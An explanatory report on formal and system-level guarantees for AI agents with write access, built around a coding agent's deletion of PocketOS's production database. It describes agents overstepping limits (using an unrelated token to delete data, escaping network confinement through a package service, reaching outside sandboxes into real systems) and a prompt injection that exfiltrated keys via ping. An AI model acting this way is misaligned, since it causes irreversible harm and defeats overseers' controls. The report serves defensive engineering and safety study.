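# Formal and system-level guarantees for AI agents that can change systems

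## What write access means, and what would count as a guarantee

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Many agents only read and search records, summarise them and answer questions. But companies now also let agents edit files, change permissions, deploy code and manage databases, and some of these actions are irreversible. A guarantee about such an agent is a stated property that holds under stated assumptions, for instance that no request from the agent can delete the live customer database. With best-effort reliability, by contrast, safety depends on the model usually behaving well, and nothing enforces a limit when it doesn't. Most of the ideas for building guarantees come from computer security, where researchers have spent half a century studying how to run untrusted programs.

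### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

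The agent had been working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details, and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It searched for a key and, in a file unrelated to the task, found an API token, which is a string of characters that authorizes a program's requests to a service. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one volumeDelete command with the volume's identifier. Railway's software carried out the deletion, which took nine seconds by Crane's account, without asking for confirmation.

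On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

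Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway keeps a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so one request destroyed both the data and the backups. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the interface.

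The two accounts are closer than they sound. Crane was describing the backups that a customer can see and restore. In December 2026 Railway's *Backups* page still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and a separate Railway guide tells customers that these backups do not protect against deleting the volume. Abdelwahab also mentions that Railway has since put a delay on deleting the backups, which suggests that they really had been deleted. The off-site copy seems to have saved PocketOS, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether that kind of recovery was possible. From the customer's side the recovery was good luck, because with a guarantee he would have known beforehand what he could get back.

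### What the agent was able to change

A model on its own only produces text. The software around it supplies a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request for that software to do something, such as run a command. The software runs it and adds the output to the text that the model processes next, and this repeats until the task ends. The model therefore acted on PocketOS's database only by writing a request, which other software with a valid credential carried out. Somebody could have put a check on that request in Cursor, on the developer's machine, or at Railway.

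Write access is the ability to change the state of a system, as opposed to reading it. DAPLab, Columbia University's Data, Agents, and Processes Lab, illustrates the difference with taxes. An agent that estimates revenue from financial records can produce a wrong answer. If the same agent files the taxes, it overwrites earlier returns and submits legally binding documents. Read access can also lead to write access. In the PocketOS case, the agent read a file containing a token that let it write to production.

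For this reason it helps to consider the agent's action boundary, meaning all the interfaces through which it can affect protected resources. The term comes from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere. At PocketOS, the boundary included every file the agent could open, every address it could send a request to, and everything that any credential in those files unlocked, although the task description suggested only staging.

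The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker, but attackers can cross the same boundary through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in data an agent reads so that the model follows them. In one case the position paper analyses, somebody hid a prompt in a code file. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, read it, collected secret keys from the developer's machine and sent them out inside a network lookup, using the ordinary diagnostic command "ping". Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly left ping off the list of commands that needed approval.

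### Instructions, permissions and the parts of a guarantee

Cursor's agent had instructions against destructive actions. When Crane asked it afterwards why it had deleted the volume, its reply repeated a rule never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. The rule came from its system prompt, the standing text that developers place ahead of a user's requests. Press coverage treated the reply as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is more careful, pointing out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. The reply is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted.

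Read literally, the rule did not apply to volumeDelete, because it is not a command in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. A sensible employee would still have understood the rule's purpose. Whether a model does depends on how it interprets the text on that occasion, and Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

Suppose Railway had instead issued a token that worked only for domain changes. The agent could have found it, misjudged the situation in the same way and sent the same request, but the API would have returned an error and the database would have been unaffected, regardless of the model's judgment.

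That hypothetical token would provide a small guarantee, with the four parts that any guarantee needs. The property is that no request carrying the token deletes a volume. The system is Railway's API, not the agent or PocketOS's infrastructure as a whole. The assumptions are that Railway's permission check has no bugs, that every route to a deletion passes through it, and that nobody can use the token to obtain a stronger one. The means of ensuring the property is a check on each request, though for other properties it could be a mathematical proof about a program.

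Spelling out the parts shows how narrow the guarantee is. If a second, more powerful token sits in a neighbouring file, the agent can use it to delete the database without violating the guarantee about the first. Crane wanted a different property, roughly that this agent cannot delete production data. To guarantee that, one has to define the system to include everything the agent can reach from the developer's machine, assume that none of it contains another working credential, and then check that assumption.

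An instruction such as "never delete without asking" does badly on the same test. The property is clear enough to a person, but a program would need definitions of what counts as deleting and what counts as asking. The main assumption is that the model will recognise every case the rule applies to and obey it each time, which is what's in doubt. If that assumption fails, nothing enforces the rule. Instructions may still be worth writing, since they probably reduce the number of bad requests, but they don't change the worst case.

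### The reference monitor and its relatives

The US Air Force had a version of this problem in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented a specialist panel's answer, which assumed that one of those users was hostile and already had a legitimate account. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not protect against such a user. An agent running on a developer's laptop with access to the developer's files is in much the same position.

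The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a resource against a list of what that program or its user may do. The list is like a grid, with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells. For an agent, the reference monitor is software outside the model that permits or refuses each action according to a policy, which corresponds to the grid.

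Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system invoke it on every access, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The third requirement was important to Anderson's criticism of existing systems. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it mostly suspended that check while the operating system was acting on the user's behalf, so the check did not run on every access. Even if the operating system counted as the mechanism at those times, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson thought that every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

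Anderson argued that any program exempt from the monitor's checks becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. Engineers later called this whole apparatus the trusted computing base, meaning the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means that the guarantee depends on these parts, not that they deserve trust. Everything outside the base can fail or turn hostile without breaking the guarantee, so designers try to keep the base small.

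*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes two further principles under the names engineers still use. One is complete mediation, which means checking that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when people tend to forget to check. For agents, this means that no action can reach a protected resource without passing the reference monitor. Railway's deletion safeguard, for example, did not cover every route. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident.

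Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it suits cases where an agent makes a mistake without being attacked. The PocketOS token clearly violated this principle. Crane had created it to manage domains, but Abdelwahab confirms that it gave account-wide access, the broadest that Railway grants.

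Railway had some form of monitor, since its API checked that the token was genuine and that it conferred the right to delete volumes. This failed to protect PocketOS partly because of the policy and partly because a reference monitor, as Anderson noted, assumes that whoever makes the request has been positively identified. A token identifies an account, and it works equally well for the founder, an automated script or an agent that found it in a file.

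### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this tradition to AI. It argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program a user runs, and enforce security outside it. The argument assumes nothing about the model, so it should hold whether a bad request comes from a hidden instruction, an honest error or a goal the model ought not to have. The trusted computing base then consists of the host operating system, the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent runs), the policy and the reference monitor. All of these have to withstand a model that probes them for weaknesses.

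The paper gives two main reasons for not relying on the model alone. First, natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so permission that depends on a model's reading of them is unreliable. Second, model behaviour is fragile. It can vary from one run to the next, and even a deterministic model can produce a forbidden action when an attacker alters its input. Attackers repeatedly got past learned defences in computer vision and have continued to do so with language models.

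The paper's evidence is eleven real attacks, each matched to the security principles it violated. This evidence supports the position better for prompt injection than for accidents like the one at PocketOS, because the analysis concentrates on outside attackers and, by the paper's count, all eleven cases involve information flowing somewhere it should not. Extending the position to an agent that wrecks a database unprompted rests on argument alone, but the extension is small because a monitor checks requests regardless of why the agent made them.

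People who prefer to make the models themselves more robust reasonably reply that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, while outside controls require engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness. The paper acknowledges this and recommends both kinds of defence, provided that the model's judgement is never the only barrier.

A more worrying objection is that a capable enough agent will escape any confinement. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations escaped theirs by using a shared service for fetching software packages to get around their network restrictions, and they eventually compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper answers that the confinement lacked complete mediation, because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis is fair but only moderately reassuring,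 because one could probably describe any escape afterwards as a breach of some principle. It is most useful to engineers before an escape, as a reason to examine shared services and indirect routes closely.

Enforcing a policy, however well, does not show that the policy captures what its owner meant, and the paper leaves checking this as an open problem. Even a modest rule for PocketOS, such as allowing the agent to delete only staging volumes, would have needed a reliable record of which volumes belonged to staging, whereas the agent, according to its own later reply, had guessed.

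## When a low failure rate is not enough

Controls outside the model take effort to build, and a company whose agent almost never destroys anything might not need them. Best-effort reliability is good enough for most software, but whether it is enough for an agent depends on how many tasks the agent performs, how much damage one error can do, and whether anyone can establish that its failure rate is as low as it looks.

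### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose an agent has a probability p = 1/10,000 of making a destructive error in each task, and an error in one task doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. The chance of at least one error in n tasks is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 63% for 10,000 tasks and about 95% for 30,000. One developer might take years to give an agent 10,000 tasks, but a company with 500 developers who each assign 20 tasks a day would reach that number in a day.

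The rate in this example is plausible. In a document on its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, of the completions (single model responses) it monitored. However, many of those actions were presumably far less serious than deleting a database, and one task can involve many completions.

Suppose the owner wants to show by testing that the failure rate is below one in a million. An agent with a true failure rate of p would get through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the owner needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 5% or less. That takes roughly 3/p trials with no failures, which statisticians call the rule of three. For one in a million, it means about three million trials. A single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. If the developers respond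 to the failure by changing the model or its instructions, they have a different system and strictly should start testing again.

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish such rates for software. They also considered the popular approach of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If the versions fail independently,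 the chance that two fail together is tiny, because it is the product of their individual failure probabilities. But confirming independence at such rates would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that a program that has run for some period without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if one knows almost nothing else about it. So an agent that has gone a month without deleting anything important has, on that evidence alone, roughly even odds of doing so for another month. Other evidence, such as the record of similar programs or the quality of the development process, can raise this estimate, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it could be enough to show that a program met the low failure rates required in aviation.

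It is easier to test many copies of an agent at once than many aircraft. A single agent would take 57 years to do three million ten-minute tasks, but 1,000 copies running at once could finish in three weeks. A large AI company could afford that, but it is much less clear that the tests would tell the company the failure rate it cares about.

### Where the formula breaks down

Copies of one model share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so a situation that misleads one copy is likely to mislead others. If a hosting company changes its interface, for example, every agent that meets the change that morning may misread it. Compared with independent failures at the same rate, clustered failures make at least one error less likely but thousands at once more likely. The hosting company is worse off, because its customers would all need their backups restored on the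 same day. Having one copy review another's work also protects a company less than it would if their failures were independent, because the reviewer may make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli had the same concern about voting programs.

A failure rate is an average over some set of inputs, and an attacker has no reason to pick inputs the way the testers did. An attacker can try thousands of hidden instructions in private, then put one that works in every web page or code file they control. An agent that misbehaves on only 1 test input in 10,000 could then fail nearly every time it reads one of those pages or files.

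Tests can also differ from deployment in ways that nobody intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during security tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models connected to the open internet.

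The same document shows how hard it is to count failures. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search left out a group of transcripts from runs with internet access. The fourth incident, from January 2026, was in that group, and Anthropic did not find it until August at the earliest. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and no other case as severe was found. This result is fairly reassuring, but a failure rate includes only the failures that somebody finds, and few companies that use agents could search on this scale.

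Whether a failure rate is low enough also depends on the size of the loss. If each task saves $5 of somebody's time and a destructive error costs $100,000, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 costs an average of $10 per task, twice what the agent saves. Even when the average is positive, a small company that permanently loses its records may not survive long enough to benefit.

### The Princeton reliability study

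Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure agents the way safety engineers measure aircraft and reactors. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

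The team ran every task five times. It also reworded the instructions, injected technical faults such as failed logins, and changed the format of the tools and data. From the results it calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up under faults, changed formats and reworded instructions |
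| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and separates its successes from its failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how severe the violations are |

A task's score for consistency of results is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeed. With five attempts, the score is 1 if all succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. Consistent failure at least lets an owner learn not to use the agent for that task.

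Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions, so test results may not carry over to real users. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

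Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in it as a breach of a hard constraint. They calculate safety by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% therefore scores 0.99, and averaging that into the overall score would make the agent look better.

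This is sensible, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. An owner worried about destructive actions needs a separate rate for the most severe violations.

The study gives some support to optimists about safety, because the most recent models broke the rules much less often than earlier ones and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. But the study is far too small to compare agents with the industrial targets it cites. Besides the aviation target, it cites a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000 for SIL 4, a standard for industrial safety systems. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, and even if none had a severe violation, that would rule out only severe violation rates above about 2.3%. The study also left out attackers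 and relied on a language model to identify violations.

### Anthropic's sandbox tests

Anthropic used more than 1,800 scenarios to test whether its models stay within their limits. Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside its sandbox, such as credentials or files, in 39% of scenarios, while Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*). Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026 and shares an underlying model with the more widely available Fable 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

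*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a separate test with a similar design. Each model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help to finish it. The test has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Anthropic distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from "misaligned use", which means using what is outside in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Faisal reports misaligned use rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the other newest models. Those newest models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

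The fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 restrains itself much more than Mythos 5 did when it finds a gap in a sandbox and has a reason to use it. Most tasks offer no such opportunity, so 3.1% is not the chance that Mythos 5.2 will misbehave on an ordinary task. If, hypothetically, 1 task in 1,000 offered one, a 3.1% rate would mean about 31 cases per million tasks, but nobody seems to know the real proportion. The results also don't cover attackers who create the opportunity themselves. Anthropic ran Siren without the safeguards in its released products, and those safeguards could make real use safer than the test.

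The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Anthropic removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly, the rate of reaching outside the boundary fell by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Many companies probably include such text in their prompts. Adding explicit rules about the boundary reduced the rate by 68% to 96%.

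When Anthropic combined its mitigations, misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models, an impressive result for best-effort methods. But zero cases in 1,700 would rule out only rates above about 0.18%, even if the scenarios were an independent sample of real work, which they are not. According to a report on the Chinese site DoNews (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*), Anthropic has also not fully established why its newer models behave better. That makes it harder to predict whether the next model will keep the improvement.

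### Other incidents

One of the best-documented incidents happened during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its report in August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, so the facts are fairly secure. But 9 in 43 is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary office work. Anthropic made that argument about its four earlier incidents, saying that such behaviour is unlikely when nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

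An incident at the coding platform Replit is closer to what happened at PocketOS. Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, according to press reports that Rabanser and colleagues cite.

The cause is much less clear in a Swedish case. In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. The claim about the agent came from unnamed sources. The channel's programme director blamed a "human factor" and a backup that did not work, and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, points out that this does not rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survives, so the producers can edit the season again. Nobody can calculate a failure rate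 from stories like these, because successful tasks don't make the news and some companies don't disclose their losses.

### When best effort is good enough

Human engineers also delete data by mistake. In 2017 an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab was trying to repair a secondary database and accidentally deleted data from the main one. By GitLab's account, the company permanently lost about six hours of database changes. If an agent makes such errors less often than the engineer who would otherwise do the work, refusing to use it could make losses more likely.

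This is a fair point, and no good figures exist for how often engineers and agents with the same access make such errors. But an agent may carry out many more tasks than the engineer did, so it can cause more losses even with a lower error rate. Careful companies also restrict who can access the production database and require a colleague to approve risky changes, rather than relying on their engineers' good behaviour alone. Treating agents like people would therefore mean giving them similar restrictions.

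Mythos 5.2's result is about twelve times better than that of Mythos 5, but a company that responds to this rapid improvement by giving its agents twelve times as many tasks, or access to twelve times as much data, has the same expected loss as before. Something like this seems to be happening. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the possible damage grows with the models' abilities and access. By May 2026 Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do in mid-2025.

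Anthropic still thinks the access is worthwhile. Its developers are more productive, and it argues that as agents learn to do the work of a person or a team, not deploying them means giving up large benefits. This is probably the best argument against strict limits, since an agent that has to stop at every doubtful step finishes less work. Even so, Anthropic caps the possible damage. In April 2026 it held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the possible damage too great.

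Best effort is enough for many uses. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant with that review but unacceptable without it.

To decide whether best effort is enough, an owner can imagine that the agent and every other copy with the same permissions take the worst action those permissions allow, all on the same night, however unlikely that is. Best effort is enough if the owner would notice in time and could afford to undo the damage, and if no outsider would suffer a serious loss. The failure rate then matters only for deciding whether the agent is worth its cost. An agent that can only edit a separate copy of some code will usually pass this test. An agent that can delete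 the only copy of customers' records fails it, however well it has behaved so far, and its owner should either remove that permission or find a guarantee that does not depend on the model's past behavior.

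## What a guarantee can state

An owner who wants a guarantee first has to decide what to guarantee. "The agent won't wreck anything" is too vague for a program to check. Several more exact statements could replace it, and they differ in what a checker needs to know. Some can be checked using only a log of what the agent did. Others depend on what the agent would have done with different inputs, or on what people could still do afterwards.

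### Six rules for one agent

A hypothetical company sells accounting software and has an agent maintain its servers and databases. The agent can create, resize and delete storage volumes and take snapshots, which are copies of a volume at one moment. It can also reorganise database tables and open an incident, a record of a fault that needs attention. It reads instructions from administrators, but also error logs and support tickets, which contain text that outsiders wrote.

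The company wants six rules to hold. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, can express most of them. Its formulas describe a trace, the sequence of steps the agent has taken. The original logic deals with infinite sequences, but agents' sessions end, so the version for finite traces fits better. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, use that version to monitor running systems. The company needs three operators:

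- □p ("always p") means that p holds at the current step and at every later one.
- ◇p ("eventually p") means that p holds at the current step or at some later one.
- O p ("once p") means that p holds at the current step or held at some earlier one.

Many authors write G and F for □ and ◇. The backward-looking operator O appears in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026), among other places. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if ... then", the rules look like this:

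| Rule | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent never deletes a production volume | □¬(delete(v) ∧ production(v)) |
| B | It takes a snapshot of a volume before deleting the volume | □(delete(v) → O snapshot(v)) |
| C | It deletes at most five volumes a day | □(n ≤ 5), where n counts deletions since midnight |
| D | Untrusted text never determines a write | For all runs t and t′: trusted(t) = trusted(t′) → writes(t) = writes(t′) |
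| E | From every state it can reach, the company can restore the earlier state within 48 hours | ∀□ ∃◇≤48h start |
| F | It eventually resolves every incident it opens | □(open(i) → ◇resolved(i)) |

The letter v stands for any volume, and i stands for any incident. Rules D and E need extra notation because they concern more than one run of the agent.

### Rules that a single trace can break

Rule A is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step. A program can check it using the current request and whether the volume belongs to production. Rule B is a temporal rule, so whether a request is allowed can depend on what came before. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) presents 30 properties for systems of cooperating agents. In one example, which has the same form as Rule B, a financial agent must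 not invest before another agent has calculated the risk.

Writing B as a formula shows how weak it is, because a three-month-old snapshot satisfies it. Crane could at first restore only a backup that old. A stronger rule would require that nothing in the volume has changed since the snapshot. But customers change the data too, so the trace would have to record their actions as well as the agent's. On a busy database, the agent would also have to stop all changes before taking the snapshot.

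Rule C is a numerical cap, so it requires a counter. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a similar cap on payments, with a separate total for each recipient and day and a trusted clock that assigns each payment to a day. The company also has to decide what to count. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, an approved attempt counts toward the quota even if nobody knows whether it succeeded. That seems right for deletions, because if only confirmed deletions counted, the agent could send ten requests before the first confirmation arrived. The formula permits five deletions just before midnight and five just after.

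These three rules are all safety properties. The standard definition comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, who treat an execution σ as an infinite sequence of states, with a finished program repeating its last state forever. A property P is the set of executions that it allows. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a point after which no continuation could bring it back into P:

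σ ∉ P → there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and β is any continuation. Rule A is broken at the first deletion of a production volume, B at the first deletion without an earlier snapshot (a later one can't help), and C at the sixth deletion in a day. Anyone with a complete log up to that step can identify the violation without knowing what happened next or in any other run. A reference monitor can therefore detect that step and block it.

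"No continuation could bring it back" means that nothing later in the trace can make it satisfy the rule again, even though the damage itself may still be repairable. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but rule A would have stayed broken because the agent had deleted a production volume.

### Promises about the future

Rule F is different. If an incident has been open for a year, somebody might still resolve it tomorrow, so no log can show that the rule has failed. Alpern and Schneider call a property a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation that satisfies it:

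for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

Winkler and colleagues use four verdicts that make the contrast clearer. A trace satisfies or violates a formula permanently if no continuation can change the verdict, and currently if some continuation can. Rule A starts out currently satisfied and becomes permanently violated when the agent first deletes a production volume. Rule F is currently violated while any incident is open and currently satisfied once the agent has resolved them all. It can alternate between these two indefinitely without reaching a permanent verdict. If the company shuts the agent down for good with an incident open, the finished trace violates the formula, but one can conclude this only by knowing that the trace has ended.

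Proving that F holds requires reasoning about the system itself, for instance by finding a quantity that shrinks with every step towards a resolution and cannot shrink forever. This is hard when a language model chooses the steps. Adding a deadline is easier. "The agent resolves every incident within 72 hours" is a safety property, because it fails at a definite moment. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, similarly classify a limit on the longest response time as a safety property, but not a limit on the average response time over all runs. The deadline makes failure visible, but a monitor that can only refuse requests cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing when requests are refused.

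Many useful guarantees combine safety and liveness. In "The database stays read-only until the migration finishes, and the migration does finish", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single executions can be split this way. The safety part rules out executions whose beginning already makes the property impossible to satisfy, and the liveness part rules out all other violations.

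### Comparing two runs

Suppose a support ticket contains the sentence "volume 17 is obsolete, please remove it". The agent takes a snapshot of volume 17, a test volume, and deletes the volume. The log satisfies rules A, B and C. Whether the agent broke rule D depends on what it would have done if the ticket had contained different text. Perhaps an administrator had also asked for the deletion and the ticket made no difference. Even if the log contains both requests, it does not show which one the deletion depended on.

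A violation of D therefore consists of two runs with the same trusted inputs (the administrators' instructions and the state of the company's own systems) but different tickets and different writes. Computer scientists call the absence of such pairs noninterference. The idea originally protected secrets by requiring that commands from users with high clearances not affect what users with low clearances observe. Rule D uses it to protect writes from untrusted text.

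Clarkson and Schneider call properties of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of traces, so one can check each trace separately. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's possible traces is one of those sets. Rule D is a 2-safety hyperproperty because two finite traces are enough to refute it.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) proved in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a monitor that watches one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm about this rule, however intelligent it is. Any run has the same writes as itself, so a single run always satisfies the rule. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is busy but not why. If it offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting, it leaks the reason,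 although each offer looks harmless on its own. Nine language models approved almost all of the assistant's actions when they reviewed them one by one, but flagged the problem when they saw the two runs together. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

A company that accepts false alarms could forbid every write after the agent has read any untrusted text. This rule is a safety property of one trace, but it would also stop an agent from doing unrelated maintenance after reading a ticket. Tracking which data influenced which request can reduce false alarms but not eliminate them.

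Language models complicate the definition further because a model can act differently on two runs with identical inputs. Taken literally, rule D would count this randomness as a violation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares probabilities instead. If two inputs differ only in their untrusted parts, each trusted result should be equally likely under both, except that untrusted text may affect whether the program finishes. Half the total difference between the two sets of probabilities is at most the chance of not finishing, averaged over the two inputs. If the agent fails to finish 2% of the time with one ticket and 4% with another, that figure is at most 3%. Under such a guarantee, an attacker might be able to stop a write, but could influence which write happens only within this limit.

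A more basic objection is that rule D forbids useful work. If a customer's ticket reports that uploads are failing because a volume is full, the agent should enlarge the volume, but then untrusted text has determined a write. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that decisions may depend on the task-relevant content of untrusted data but not on manipulation. Pandey and colleagues' definition can accommodate this because it compares only runs that agree on the information the policy lets the agent use. The company could, for example, let the agent use only the volume name and the reported fault from the ticket. Garby and colleagues give programmers an explicit command for declaring an untrusted value acceptable, so a reviewer can at least find every exception. Somebody still has to decide which exceptions are reasonable, and an attacker can still submit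 false information that they allow, for instance by reporting that a half-empty volume is full.

### What people could still do

Rule E is written in branching-time logic, which treats the future as a tree of possible paths. The symbol ∀ means "on every path" and ∃ means "on some path", so ∀□ ∃◇≤48h start means that from every state the agent can reach, some path leads back to the starting state within 48 hours. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, gives the same formula without the time limit.

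A single run is not enough to determine whether such a rule holds. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives the example of a system that can recover from a fault but also has a run in which it stays in the faulty state forever. That run doesn't violate recoverability, because recovery was always possible. Lecture slides by Mike Gordon at Cambridge contain a short proof that formulas about single runs cannot express recoverability. To apply the proof to the company, consider two systems in which the agent has just deleted a volume. In the first, an administrator can restore the volume at any time but might never do so. In the second, there is no backup, so the volume stays deleted. The second system's only run is also a possible run of the first, so any formula that holds for every run of the first also holds for the second, even though only the first is recoverable.

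It follows from the proof that removing possible behaviours can break rule E, although it can't break a rule about single traces. For example, if the company bans overwriting production volumes, it may also block the command that restores them.

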